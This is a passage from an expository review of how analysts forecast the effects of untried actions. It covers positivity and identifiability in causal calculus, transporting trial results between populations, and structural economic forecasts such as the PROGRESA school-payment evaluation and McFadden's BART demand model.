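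When a mechanism has several inputs, the log must also contain the right combinations of them. *Notes on Forré's Notion of Conditional Independence and Causal Calculus* (Chen, 2026) gives an example in which a background variable $Z$ averages zero, a cause $X$ always equals $Z$ in the data, and an outcome $Y$ equals $X+Z$ plus noise. The diagram passes the back-door criterion, a standard graphical test of whether adjusting for $Z$ removes confounding. But because $X$ and $Z$ never differ in the data, the rule "$Y$ averages $2X$" fits exactly as well as the rule "$Y$ averages $X+Z$". If somebody sets $X$ to 1 and leaves $Z$ alone, the true average of $Y$ is 1, but an analyst who adjusts for $Z$ using the rule $2X$ gets 2. Even if such a log contains every value of $X$ and every value of $Z$, it has no data on the effect of changing one without the other.

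On the other hand, an analyst can sometimes use data on the parts of a system to predict how the whole will behave, even if the whole has never been observed. *Symmetries and Causality* (Rabel and Runge, 2026) describes a production process that repeats three steps, one of which a manufacturer wants to upgrade. The manufacturer has records from the existing line and separate test results for the new step, but has never run the upgraded line. The paper's method models each step using the records in which that step occurs, then chains the steps together to predict the state of the upgraded line after several cycles.

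Rabel and Runge work out which records an analyst may pool by using symmetries, which are changes that leave a mechanism as it was, such as moving from one day to another. In one of their examples, a cause affects an intermediate variable in a way that differs between sites but not between days, and the intermediate variable affects the outcome in a way that differs between days but not between sites. Each pairing of site and day has a single record, which is too little to estimate anything. With 100 sites and 100 days, however, an analyst can learn the first link at a given site from that site's 100 records, and the second link on a given day from that day's 100 records. Combining the two links gives the cause's effect on the outcome for that site on that day.

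This extends the older transportability results to data that don't consist of independent repetitions of one situation, but it does not cover new inputs. Rabel and Runge write, "We cannot generally extrapolate to arguments we have never observed." They formally assume that an analyst may apply a learned mechanism only to inputs that had some probability in the data, and they add that other approaches rely on the same assumption, usually without stating it. In their models, interventions are mechanisms that somebody already knows, like the 95% in the forecast for home visits.

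### Do-calculus needs positivity too

Do-calculus still has this problem, even though an analyst applies its rules by checking paths in a diagram, without looking at the data. The rules produce formulas that contain conditional probabilities, and a conditional probability has no definite value if its condition never occurs. The theorems exclude this case by assuming positivity, which in its strict form means that every combination of values of the observed variables has a probability above zero.

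*Revisiting the General Identifiability Problem* (Kivva, Mokhtarian and colleagues, 2022) shows what happens without it. The paper's counterexample is abstract, but a story about siblings fits it. A clinic tosses a coin to decide whether to phone both an elder and a younger sibling about their separate appointments, or neither. A hidden family habit also influences whether each of them attends. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be the calls to the elder and the younger sibling, and let $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ be their attendance. The diagram has arrows from $X_1$ to $Y_1$ and from $X_2$ to $Y_2$. The two calls share a hidden cause, the coin toss, and the two attendances share another, the family habit.

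In the log, the probability that the siblings both attend or both stay away is 5/9 when the clinic phones neither of them and 4/9 when it phones both. Kivva and colleagues construct two models that match every probability in the log, one in which only the call to the younger sibling has any influence and one in which only the call to the elder does. Both models fit because the clinic never makes one call without the other.

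Now the clinic considers phoning only the younger sibling. The probability that the two do the same is 4/9 if the younger sibling's call is the one that matters and 5/9 if the elder's is. (The paper prints these figures as the probability that both outcomes equal 0, which in each model is half as large.) Do-calculus nevertheless classes the effect as identifiable and gives the formula

$$P(y_1,y_2\mid do(x_1,x_2))=P(y_1\mid x_1,x_2)\,P(y_2\mid y_1,x_1,x_2)$$

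For a call to the younger sibling alone, both factors condition on an event that never happened, so computing them would give 0/0.

Lee and colleagues did not assume positivity in their 2019 algorithm for combining several experiments. Kivva and colleagues point out that, without this assumption, the algorithm can classify an effect as identifiable when it is not. Adding the assumption undermines the proof that the algorithm finds every identifiable effect, because that proof relies on models in which some observations have probability zero. Kivva and colleagues therefore provide a new algorithm with proofs that hold under strict positivity.

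Most problems don't require strict positivity. Kivva and colleagues cite a weaker condition from Shpitser and Pearl under which do-calculus remains valid for observational data. It requires every combination of treatments to have some chance of occurring, whatever the values of the treatments' observed direct causes. The siblings fail this condition too, because one of them never gets a call alone.

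Chen and Darwiche (2024), in *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies*, make positivity an explicit input to the problem, along with the diagram and the list of observed variables. One of their examples has the same structure as estimating the effect of a phone call on attendance when a clinic calls older patients more often, so the analyst must adjust for age. Strict positivity would require every combination of age, call and attendance to occur, so some older patients who got a call would have to miss their appointments. They show that the analyst needs only $P(\text{call}\mid\text{age})>0$ for both calling and not calling in each age group, so the effect can be identified even if every older patient who got a call attended.

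Under the weaker conditions, the log can contain less about outcomes and background variables, but the treatment must still vary. Chen and Darwiche prove that if a treatment affects the outcome by some route that does not pass through another treatment, its effect is not identifiable unless every value of the treatment has a positive probability. This holds even if the log records every variable in the diagram. In the clinic's case, the reminder has a value, home visits, with probability zero, so the diagram and log could not have produced 58.5% without the outside figure of 95%.

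Additional knowledge sometimes makes an effect identifiable when the diagram alone does not. A companion paper, *Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024), treats positivity as one of several kinds of constraint on the models an analyst has to consider. Another kind is the knowledge that a hidden cause matters only in certain circumstances, for example that a patient's habits affect attendance after a letter but not after a call. Each constraint rules out some models, and those that remain may all imply the same effect.

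Various sufficient positivity conditions for the calculus are known, but finding the necessary ones remains an open problem (Chen and Mooij, 2026, *Complete Causal Identification from Ancestral Graphs under Selection Bias*). An analyst can rely on the formula if one of the sufficient conditions holds. Otherwise the formula may still be right, but there is no general guarantee that it is.

### When the new action responds to a hidden cause

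In all these examples, the new action sets a variable without regard to anything hidden, but real decision-makers often respond to things that the log omits. For example, a new receptionist may know the patients personally and spend longer on the phone with those who care most about their health.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study what an analyst can predict in such cases. Let $X$ be the length of a patient's calls, $Y$ the number of appointments the patient keeps in a year, and $H$ how much the patient cares, which nobody records. Let $A$ be a random influence on call length, such as which member of staff happens to be on duty. If every variable is measured from its average, their model is

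$$H=\sigma\varepsilon_H,\qquad X=\gamma A+\varepsilon_X+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}H,\qquad Y=\beta X+\varepsilon_Y+\tfrac{1}{\sigma}H$$

The $\varepsilon$ terms are independent chance influences, $\beta$ is the true effect of call length, and $\sigma$ sets the scale of the hidden variable. In the equations for $X$ and $Y$, the hidden term $H/\sigma$ equals $\varepsilon_H$, so $\sigma$ cancels. The records of $A$, $X$ and $Y$ therefore do not depend on $\sigma$.

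The new receptionist sets $X=iH$, where $i$ is a positive number that the analyst knows. Substituting $H=X/i$ into the equation for $Y$ gives

$$Y=\left(\beta+\frac{1}{i\sigma}\right)X+\varepsilon_Y$$

The best slope $b$ for predicting $Y$ from $X$ under the new receptionist is $\beta+1/(i\sigma)$. With $\beta=1$ and $i=1$, the best slope is 2 if $\sigma=1$ and 11 if $\sigma=0.1$, and the analyst can't tell which is right from the old data, however much of it there is.

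Christiansen and colleagues prove that this failure remains even if the analyst knows $\beta$ exactly, which the random influence $A$ may make possible. For any slope other than $\beta$, some model that fits the data makes the average squared error exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount. In such a model, a large $\sigma$ makes call lengths vary enormously under the new receptionist, which magnifies any error in the slope. With $\beta$ itself, the average squared error exceeds the best achievable by at most the variance of $\varepsilon_H$. But that excess does not shrink with more data, so no slope is close to the best in every model that fits.

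Prediction becomes possible again if the analyst can restrict how the new action uses the hidden cause. Christiansen and colleagues describe two sufficient restrictions:

1. The action may cut the link between $H$ and $X$, as it does when the clinic sets call lengths at random. The true causal relation between $X$ and $Y$ is then the best predictor. If the analyst has to prepare for several possible actions and at least one of them cuts the link, the causal relation also has the smallest worst-case error.
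2. The action may leave the influence of $H$ on $X$ as it was, as it does when staff add five minutes to every call. The old data can then show how $X$ and $Y$ will vary together. The best predictor generally differs from the causal relation, because call length still carries information about how much the patient cares.

A forecaster who uses that information takes a risk. Christiansen and colleagues show that a predictor tuned to an expected set of actions can do worse than one that uses only the causal relation if the real action falls outside that set.

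Under either restriction, the analyst still needs to know how the mechanisms behave at the values that the new action produces. These are the sufficient conditions that Christiansen and colleagues give:

| | $X$ stays within its logged range | $X$ leaves its logged range |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes $X$ directly | The effect of $X$ on $Y$ within that range | The same, plus a rule that fixes the effect outside the range |
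| The action changes $A$, which then changes $X$ | The effect of $X$ on $Y$ within that range, plus the effect of the new $A$ on $X$ | All of these |

One such rule is that the effect continues in a straight line beyond the logged values. Assuming only continuity is not enough, since two continuous curves can agree on every logged call length and differ by any amount beyond the logged range. A limit on steepness gives an approximate answer. If neither curve can rise or fall by more than $K$ per minute, two curves that agree within the logged range can differ by at most $2K\delta$ at $\delta$ minutes outside it. Suppose the longest logged call lasted 10 minutes and an extra minute never changes the number of kept appointments by more than 0.2. The two curves then differ by at most two appointments at 15 minutes.

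An untried reminder belongs in the lower row of the table because it affects attendance through another variable. For this case, Christiansen and colleagues prove separately that the old data do not support prediction at unseen values of $A$ if a hidden cause links $X$ and $Y$ and the effect of $A$ on $X$ could be any continuous function. This holds even if the analyst knows that $X$ affects $Y$ linearly. After the change, a patient with unusually long calls might care a great deal, or the new $A$ might have lengthened everybody's calls. The analyst cannot tell which without knowing how far the new $A$ moves $X$.

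## Can knowledge of a mechanism fill gaps that the diagram leaves?

A causal diagram has the same arrows whether a treatment prevents a fixed number of deaths per 1,000 people or a fixed share of deaths. The difference matters when a forecaster applies a result from one place to another with a different death rate. Suppose a food supplement reduces child deaths in a trial from 10 per 1,000 to 7. In another country, 20 children per 1,000 die and nobody takes the supplement. Introducing it there would reduce deaths to 17 per 1,000 if it prevents 3 deaths per 1,000 everywhere, or to 14 if it prevents 30% of deaths everywhere.

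The methods in the earlier sections cannot determine which of these answers is right. If the countries differ in unmeasured causes of death, the marker belongs on death itself, and no transport formula exists. *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms* (Cinelli and Pearl, 2020) shows that an analyst who knows something about how the supplement works may still be able to give a numerical answer.

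### When a risk ratio carries over

Let $b$ be the share of children who would die without the supplement. Let $s$ be the share of those children whom the supplement would save, and let $h$ be the share of the other children whom it would kill. If every child takes it, the death rate is

$$(1-s)\,b+h\,(1-b)$$

This holds anywhere by definition. The assumption is that $s$ and $h$ are the same in both countries, even though $b$ differs. If the supplement also never kills, then $h=0$ and the death rate with the supplement is $(1-s)b$. Dividing by $b$ gives a risk ratio of $1-s$ in both countries. The trial's estimate of this ratio is 7/10, so the predicted death rate with the supplement in the second country is 0.7 × 20 = 14 deaths per 1,000.

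For a treatment that can kill but never saves anyone, the ratio of survival rates carries over instead. Cinelli and Pearl's example is an imaginary trial of Russian roulette in Los Angeles, in which 17.5% of players and 1% of non-players die. Playing therefore kills a fraction $h=(0.175-0.01)/0.99=1/6$ of the people who would otherwise survive. In New York, 5% die without playing, so if everybody there played, 0.05 + 0.95/6 = 20.8% would die. Carrying over the risk ratio would give 87.5%.

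The structural equation is $Y=H\lor(X\land B)$. A person dies if other causes are enough to kill ($H$), or if the person plays ($X$) and the chamber is loaded ($B$). The selection diagram has a marker on $H$ but not on $B$, and nothing links $H$ and $B$. Nobody has to measure the many things that make up $H$, because they affect the outcome only by determining whether the person would have died anyway.

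Anyone who knows that the revolver has six chambers and one bullet can work out the 1/6 probability without a trial. Knowing the mechanism lets them predict the result of an action that nobody has tried. We have no comparable knowledge of how the supplement works, so its 30% has to come from a trial somewhere. Cinelli and Pearl don't address how scientists come to know the equations that describe such mechanisms, only what follows once they do.

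### If the treatment might also harm

A single trial cannot separate $s$ from $h$. The fall from 10 deaths to 7 fits a supplement that saves 30% of the children who would have died and harms nobody. It fits equally well a supplement that saves all of them and kills about 7 per 1,000 of the rest. Cinelli and Pearl's bounds come from searching every pair of values that agrees with the trial:

| Deaths per 1,000 without the supplement | With it, if it never kills | With it, if it saves everyone at risk but kills others |
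|---|---|---|
| 10 (the trial) | 7 | 7 |
| 20 | 14 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 7.0 |

The first country's trial therefore guarantees that the supplement will help in a country where more children die than in the first, as long as $s$ and $h$ are the same there. In a country where fewer children die, the supplement could raise the death rate, so the ministry has to know that the supplement never kills before relying on the figure of 3.5.

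A second trial, in a place with a different death rate, gives a second equation, and the two together usually determine both $s$ and $h$. They can also show that the assumption of equal $s$ and $h$ in both places is false. Suppose Chicago runs the roulette trial too and finds that 25% of players die, against 10% of the others. The two cities' results then give $h=1/6$ and $s=0$, so the data show that the game saves nobody. If still 25% of players but only 5% of non-players had died in Chicago, the equations would have given $s=-1.03$. No share can be negative, so $s$ and $h$ could not have been the same in both cities.

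### Vitamin A and child deaths

Cinelli and Pearl try the method on three real trials of vitamin A, in Aceh and West Java in Indonesia and in Sarlahi in Nepal. The death rates below come from the trials' counts, and the last two columns show the Aceh result applied to the other two places by simple arithmetic.

| Trial | Deaths per 1,000 without vitamin A | Deaths per 1,000 with vitamin A | Prediction from Aceh, same ratio | Prediction from Aceh, same difference |
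|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aceh | 10.6 | 7.8 | | |
| West Java | 45.9 | 32.2 | 33.5 | 43.0 |
| Sarlahi | 14.8 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.0 |

West Java is the more informative case because its death rate was over four times that of Aceh. The constant ratio misses the observed figure by about 1 death per 1,000 and the constant difference by about 11. Allowing for chance and assuming that vitamin A never kills, Cinelli and Pearl estimated that 96.7% of treated children in West Java would survive, with a 95% interval from 95.6% to 97.5%. The trial found 96.8%. Without assuming that vitamin A never kills, the interval ran from 96.2% to 99.2%, still above the 95.4% who survived without treatment.

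They then combined Aceh and West Java to predict survival in Sarlahi, this time without assuming that vitamin A is harmless. They predicted 98.9%, which matched the trial. The prediction used estimates that vitamin A saves 35% of the children who would otherwise die (interval 21% to 48%) and kills 0.1% of the others (0% to 0.4%). The second figure is not quite negligible, since 0.1% is 1 child per 1,000 and vitamin A prevented only about 4 deaths per 1,000 in Sarlahi.

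These results are good, though the test was lenient. All three trials had ended decades earlier, so Cinelli and Pearl could see the trial results when they chose the model. The West Java trial gave children the vitamin in fortified monosodium glutamate, a flavouring, so the comparison also assumes that the form of the dose did not matter.

The model leaves out causes of death that vitamin A cannot affect. Suppose that all 10 deaths in the imaginary trial were from measles and diarrhoea, while 8 of the 20 in the second country are from drowning. The supplement then prevents 30% of the other 12 deaths, and 16.4 per 1,000 remain instead of 14. For this reason, Cinelli and Pearl advise caution in places where measles and diarrhoea are not the main killers. Recognising the problem requires knowing what children in the second country die of. Studying the supplement's biology more closely would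 not reveal it, because the supplement works the same way in both countries.

### A dispute over diagrams

Cinelli and Pearl were answering the epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt, who thinks that selection diagrams make analysts look for the wrong thing. Huitfeldt (2019), in *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine*, gives the example of a trial in men that finds homeopathy has no effect on heart disease. Most people would expect the same in women. But an analyst using a standard selection diagram cannot conclude this without measuring every cause of heart disease that differs between men and women. The method transports the outcomes of treated people, which depend on all those causes, but doctors want to transport the size of the effect.

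Effect sizes depend on the scale used to measure them. In another of Huitfeldt's examples, 1% of patients on a placebo and 2% on a drug have an allergic reaction. A new patient with a severe peanut allergy has a 10% risk even without the drug. Doubling that risk gives 20%, while applying the ratio between the proportions who have no reaction on the drug and on the placebo gives 10.9%. Huitfeldt argues for 10.9% because that ratio has a plausible physical meaning, which is that about 99% of people lack whatever makes a person react to this drug, and the peanut allergy has no bearing on that.

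Cinelli and Pearl accept these conclusions but derive them from a structural model. They agree that a standard selection diagram is not enough, because the conclusions depend on the form of the outcome's equation, which the arrows do not specify. In a forum post under the paper's title, Cinelli nevertheless calls selection diagrams "indispensable" once the analyst has added the equation.

Their best argument uses Huitfeldt's own example of an antibiotic that works only against bacteria with a certain gene. Even if the gene is equally common in two populations, the antibiotic can save different shares of the patients who would otherwise die. For example, half the patients in each of two hospitals might have bacteria with the gene. In the first hospital, 10 patients in 100 would die untreated, and 8 of those 10 have bacteria with the gene, so the antibiotic saves 80% of them. In the second,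 40 in 100 would die untreated, and 24 of those 40 have bacteria with the gene, so it saves 60%. This can happen if some hidden factor affects both which strain patients catch and how frail they are. An analyst who draws the diagram has to decide whether such a factor exists, a step missing from the verbal argument that the shares should be equal because the gene is equally common.

Huitfeldt was right about what the standard diagram omits, and other epidemiologists have said the same. Nilsson, Bonander and colleagues (2021), in *A directed acyclic graph for interactions*, point out that ordinary causal diagrams cannot show whether two causes interact on the scale of interest, and propose a new kind of diagram that can. More important for a forecaster, both sides agree that the prediction needs a claim about how causes combine, and that someone has to supply that claim from outside the diagram.

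### A trial without women

Sometimes the data lack a whole group of people. In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2024) consider a clinic that wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. It could send text messages offering either a home testing kit or an appointment at a walk-in centre. A trial elsewhere compared the two messages, but the clinic's version of the trial data includes only men. More than half of the clinic's patients are women.

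Reweighting by age, as in the example of the two towns, can adapt the men's results only to the clinic's men. Writing $Y^a$ for whether a patient gets tested after message $a$, and an asterisk for the clinic, the average splits into two parts:

$$E^*[Y^a]=P^*(\text{man})\,E^*[Y^a\mid\text{man}]+P^*(\text{woman})\,E^*[Y^a\mid\text{woman}]$$

The clinic's records give both shares, and the trial gives the men's average. Nothing in either data set gives the women's.

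Analysts commonly respond by answering the question for men only, or by leaving gender out of the adjustment. Zivich and colleagues propose to fill the gap with a simulation model built from outside knowledge. In their example the probability that a patient gets tested is

$$\operatorname{expit}\big(\underbrace{\alpha_0+\alpha_1a+\alpha_2V}_{\text{statistical part}}+\underbrace{\beta_0W+\beta_1aW}_{\text{simulated part}}\big)$$

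Here $a$ is 1 for the kit and 0 for the walk-in centre, $V$ is age, $W$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and expit is a function that turns any number into a probability. The $\alpha$ values come from the trial. The $\beta$ values describe how women differ from men in how often they get tested after the walk-in message and in how they respond to the kit. The analyst gives each $\beta$ a range of plausible values. A computer then draws one set of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ values, resamples the clinic's patients, and calculates the effect, repeating these steps thousands of times. The spread of the results reflects uncertainty about the outside knowledge as well as chance in the data.

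Suppose the kit raises testing by 0.20 among men, and half the clinic's patients are women. Evidence from elsewhere suggests that the effect in women is 0.05 lower, but it could be anything from 0.15 lower to 0.05 higher. The central estimate for the clinic is then 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.175, with a range from 0.125 to 0.225. If an analyst assumed nothing about the effect in women, it could be anything from −1 to 1, and the range for the clinic would be −0.40 to 0.60.

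The usual responses make stronger assumptions than they appear to. Leaving gender out and applying the men-only answer to the whole clinic each amount to setting both $\beta$ values to exactly zero. Zivich and colleagues argue that assuming a range of values is weaker than assuming exactly zero, even though it takes more work to set up.

### What happens when the simulated part is wrong

Zivich and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which they knew that the true effect was 0.217. Women responded less to the kit than men did, and two-thirds of the clinic's patients were women. These are the results for one of their two estimators, averaged over 2,000 runs with 1,000 men in the trial:

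| Assumption about how women differ | Average error | Average width of the 95% interval | Intervals that contained the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference, with certainty | +0.105 | 0.111 | 4% |
| Unknown difference, centred on zero | +0.078 | 0.430 | 100% |
| Estimated from a second trial that included women | −0.002 | 0.168 | 98% |
| The same estimates with their signs reversed | +0.205 | 0.163 | 0% |

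The method nearly eliminated the error when the outside knowledge was good. When the signs were reversed, it almost doubled the kit's apparent benefit, and the interval was about as narrow as the accurate one, so a reader who saw only the interval could not have detected the mistake. The vague assumption was safe, but it left an interval 43 percentage points wide.

The good outside knowledge in the third row came from a simulated trial of 2,000 people that included women. Zivich and colleagues also tried the method on a real trial, called GetTested, by removing the women and checking the estimates against the full data. Assuming no difference overstated the benefit of the kit. Using accurate $\beta$ values gave estimates close to the full-data answer, but those values came from the full data, including the removed women. Both exercises show that the calculation works when the outside knowledge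 is right, but not how often analysts without such a trial would get it right.

For real cases, they suggest drawing on trials of similar treatments, observational studies, research on how the body processes a drug, animal experiments and expert panels. An analyst can also build the simulated part from smaller steps, such as the chance that a woman reads the text message and the chance that she then completes an online order. An untried action such as the home visit needs the same sort of work. Each step may have its own data, but the analyst still has to know what the steps are.

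### Gaps along a scale

Trials also exclude people by numerical limits. An HIV trial, for instance, may admit only patients whose count of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys, is below or above a threshold. *Synthesis estimators for transportability with positivity violations by a continuous covariate* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to such cases and applies it to women with HIV, comparing the effects of two-drug and one-drug therapy on CD4 counts after 20 weeks.

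Suppose a trial admits patients with counts between 200 and 500, and the advantage of the second drug falls steadily from 60 cells at 200 to 30 at 500. For a patient with a count of 800, a straight line predicts no advantage, while a curve that levels off at 500 predicts 30 cells. Both fit the trial's data perfectly. The method lets the analyst use one curve inside the trial's range and another outside it, and take the outer one from other research. Its guarantee holds only if the true curve is among those considered, which the analyst cannot confirm from the trial's data.

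Researchers have used the same approach to estimate the average systolic blood pressure of American children aged 2 to 17. The national health survey of 2017–2018 did not measure blood pressure in children under 8. Using outside information for these younger children, the researchers estimated an average of 100.5 (95% interval 99.9 to 101.0), notably lower than the average of the measured children or an extrapolation from them. They also checked the outside model at the ages the survey did measure, and it predicted blood pressure well. A model that fails where there are data deserves little trust elsewhere, but one that passes this check could still be wrong about toddlers.

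### Advice for health researchers in 2026

More sophisticated statistical methods still require outside knowledge. *Comparing the Performance of Estimators for Transporting Trial Treatment Effects*, Tai and Lin's abstract for a November 2026 conference, compares seven estimators on simulated trials, some of which left out a group present in the target population. Several estimators had almost no bias when the outcome continued in a straight line into the missing group, but all seven were badly biased when it curved. The seven included "doubly robust" estimators, which stay accurate if either of their two component models is right. Tai and Lin take this as support for combining statistical and mathematical models, though their simulation did not test that combination.

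Official guidance is more cautious. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out principles that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology endorsed in May 2026. Adamson and colleagues tell researchers not to transport an effect when they cannot reasonably meet the positivity condition, or when they lack data on the traits that change the effect. Researchers can instead describe how the populations differ, ask experts how much the differences matter, compare results from other sources, or collect new data in the target population. Adamson and colleagues also accept that the choice of scale can shorten the list of variables to adjust for, and that diagrams alone cannot justify that choice.

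Zivich and colleagues would object that the clinic has to offer its female patients something while it waits for better data, and that putting off a decision is also a decision. The two positions are closer than they seem, because the simulated part is also built from expert judgement and results from elsewhere. The guidance is right that a formal estimate can make such material look firmer than it is, as happened with the reversed signs. An advantage of a range is that others can see and change what the analyst assumed about women.

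Health researchers have little practical experience with these methods. *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations* (Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues, 2025) searched the literature up to December 2024 and found 64 studies that had transported an effect between populations. Only 20 aimed to answer a practical question, and the other 44 mainly presented new methods. Nine of the 20 had no treatment and outcome data from the target population, so researchers could not check the transported result against what happened there.

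## How do economists forecast a policy that has never been tried?

Economists have forecast the effects of untried policies since at least the 1970s, and in several cases they later compared the forecast with what happened. Their main method is structural estimation, which has three steps:

1. Write down a model of how people choose: what they want, what they can afford and which options they have.
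2. Use data on past choices to estimate the parts of the model that the policy should leave unchanged, such as how much parents value schooling compared with money.
3. Change the part that the policy alters, usually prices or incomes, and compute what people would then choose.

The mechanism here is a person's decision, which depends on prices and incomes. As in the forecast of home visits, the data have to cover the prices and incomes that the policy would produce, but they don't have to include the policy itself.

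The economist Jacob Marschak set out the problem in 1953. He used the word "structure" for the relations that describe human behaviour, institutions and technology, together with the probabilities of the chance influences on them. His ideas became widely known only after Robert Lucas published a critique of economic forecasting in 1976. The large forecasting models of the time contained equations fitted to behaviour under past policies. Lucas argued that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so the equations change too. For example, families might save most of a one-off tax rebate but spend most of a permanent tax cut, so a spending rule fitted to rebates would mislead a government planning the cut. Rust (2014) writes in *The Limits of Inference with Theory* that the critique largely discredited those models and encouraged economists to estimate preferences instead.

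### Using wages to forecast the effect of a payment

Suppose a government plans to pay families whose child attends school. Schooling is already free for everybody, so the data contain no families who faced a different price. Todd and Wolpin (2006), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of Social Programs*, show how a forecaster can use differences in children's wages instead.

Let $y$ be the family's income apart from anything the child earns. The child either attends school ($s=1$) or works for a wage $w$ ($s=0$). Without the programme, the family can spend $y+w(1-s)$. If the government pays $t$ for attendance, the family can spend

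$$c=y+w(1-s)+ts=(y+t)+(w-t)(1-s)$$

The right-hand side is the budget of an unpaid family with income $y+t$ and child wage $w-t$. Take a family with an income of 100, a child wage of 20 and a payment of 5. It has 105 to spend if the child goes to school and 120 if the child works. An unpaid family with an income of 105 and a child wage of 15 has the same two options.

Suppose that before the programme, 70% of children in families at (100, 20) attend school, compared with 76% in families at (105, 15). If the government starts paying the first group, they should behave as the second group already does, so the forecast effect is 6 percentage points. The forecaster repeats this for every family and averages the results.

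The calculation requires only that parents who face the same budget make the same choices on average. It doesn't specify how they weigh schooling against money. Marschak, too, had emphasised that a forecaster may need only part of the structure to predict a particular policy's effect.

### What the calculation assumes

The forecast assumes that the payment affects the decision only as money. This assumption would fail if families felt ashamed to take the payment, or if they came to see attendance as a duty to the state. In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Todd and Wolpin (2023) give the example of a welfare benefit that some women do not claim because claiming is embarrassing. Researchers can infer how strong the embarrassment is from the share of entitled women who don't claim, but only once the programme exists. The effect can be large. Rust cites an estimate that only 69% of the families entitled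 to America's main cash welfare programme took part in it.

The method also requires that every child either study or work. Suppose some children stay at home instead. The paid family then has 100 to spend, because it receives neither the wage nor the payment, while the unpaid family it is matched with has 105. No choice of income and wage for the unpaid family makes all three options match. Because the unpaid family gives up less money when the child stays at home, the method will tend to forecast too small an effect on attendance. Todd and Wolpin note that a forecast is still possible, but only by choosing a formula for the family's preferences.

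The forecast assumes that families who face different wages have the same mix of preferences and circumstances. Suppose villages with low child wages are also farther from a school, and the distance lowers attendance there by 4 points. Without that disadvantage, attendance at (105, 15) would have been 80%, so the true effect of the payment is 10 points rather than 6. The forecast also assumes that wages stay the same. If the programme takes many children out of work, employers may raise the wage to attract those who remain, which would reduce the programme's effect on attendance.

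Finally, the data must contain the matching families. If the lowest child wage in the data is 12, a forecaster can find matches for a family with a wage of 20 only for payments of up to 8. A payment of 10 would require unpaid families with a wage of 10, which the data don't include. A payment of 25 would require a wage of −5, meaning the child would have to pay to work. Large payments therefore bring back the overlap problem, and the forecaster again has to use a formula to extrapolate beyond the data.

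### The Mexican experiment

Mexico gave economists an unusually good opportunity to test such forecasts. In 1997 its government introduced PROGRESA, which paid poor rural families whose children attended school regularly. The monthly payment ranged from 70 pesos for a child in third grade to 255 for a girl in ninth grade. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly assigned 320 villages to receive it and 186 to serve as controls.

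Todd and Wolpin applied the matching calculation to the control villages alone, then compared the forecasts with the experiment's results. The effects below are in percentage points of school enrolment. The last two columns give the share of children with no suitable match in the data.

| Children | Forecast effect | Effect in the experiment | No match, actual payment | No match, payment 1.5 times as large |
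|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boys aged 12–13 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 11% | 63% |
| Boys aged 14–15 | 5.7 | 1.6 | 11% | 57% |
| Girls aged 12–13 | 6.8 | 7.7 | 10% | 37% |
| Girls aged 14–15 | 9.9 | 14.8 | 11% | 39% |

The method correctly forecast that the programme would have a larger effect on girls than on boys, and its forecast for younger girls was close. It was wrong for boys in both age groups. The forecast for all boys together was 2.1 points, against 2.8 in the experiment, but it was this close mainly because the errors for younger and older boys offset each other.

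Each group had only about 180 to 230 children, so chance probably explains some of the misses. Todd and Wolpin also measured wages crudely, using the minimum wage of day labourers in each village, so the comparison is largely between villages, which may differ in other ways. Their estimates also averaged over families whose wages were up to 200 pesos from the target, a distance about as large as the payments.

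The missing third option may have contributed to the low forecasts for girls, since many older girls stayed at home. It cannot explain why the forecast for older boys was too high.

The last column shows how quickly matches run out as the subsidy grows. Child wages ranged from 330 to 1,320 pesos a month, with a median of 550. If the government had paid 1.5 times as much, a ninth-grade girl with the median wage would have needed a match with a wage of about 168 pesos, roughly half the lowest wage in any village. Any forecast for the larger programme therefore left out more than half of the boys and more than a third of the girls.

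### A model of family decisions over many years

Todd and Wolpin also built a much more detailed model, described in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (2003). In it, a married couple decides each year whether to have another child and whether each child will go to school, stay at home or, from age 12, work. Their decisions depend on wages, the distance to a school, the children's progress so far and what the couple expects in the future. The model has three types of household, which differ in their preferences and what they can earn.

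This model needs explicit formulas for preferences, but it can represent children who stay at home. Todd and Wolpin estimated it with data from the control villages and from the treated villages before the payments began. They then added the payments to each family's budget, computed the new choices and compared them with what the treated families did. They found that the predictions "track the experimental results closely", and Rust, who is critical of much work of this kind, calls them reasonably accurate. The experiment had raised attendance by 5 to 15 percentage points after a year, depending on age and sex.

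The model fitted some of the data used to estimate it less well. It overpredicted the wages of working children by about 10% for boys and 28% for girls. These errors are a concern because the model uses wage differences to predict how families would respond to a payment.

Economists build such a model to evaluate programmes that the experiment did not include. Almost all Mexican children attended grades three to five anyway, so payments for those grades had little effect on attendance. Todd and Wolpin calculated that the government could stop these payments and, at about the same cost per family, raise those for grades six to nine by about 45%. The model predicted that this change would raise the share of children who finish ninth grade by 3.4 percentage points for girls and 3.8 for boys, though slightly fewer children would complete sixth grade.

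The economists Orazio Attanasio, Costas Meghir and Ana Santiago also found a large benefit from moving money to the older children. They used a rival model that treated each child's schooling as a separate decision, and they included the treated villages when estimating it. The two models are quite different, so their agreement gives the reform some support, although both drew on the same experiment. The experiment could not have tested the reform directly, because Mexican law prohibited offering different payments to different eligible families.

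### Forecasting the use of a new railway

A new railway adds an option that people have never had, unlike a subsidy, which changes the price of a familiar one. In the early 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden set out to forecast how many people would use BART, the rail system then under construction around San Francisco.

McFadden treated each way of travelling as a bundle of features, such as travel time, cost and distance to the nearest stop. Commuters' choices between existing options show how much each feature matters to them. The railway's plans give its features. If $V_i$ is the value of option $i$ computed from its features, the standard version of the model gives the probability of choosing it as

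$$P(i)=\frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

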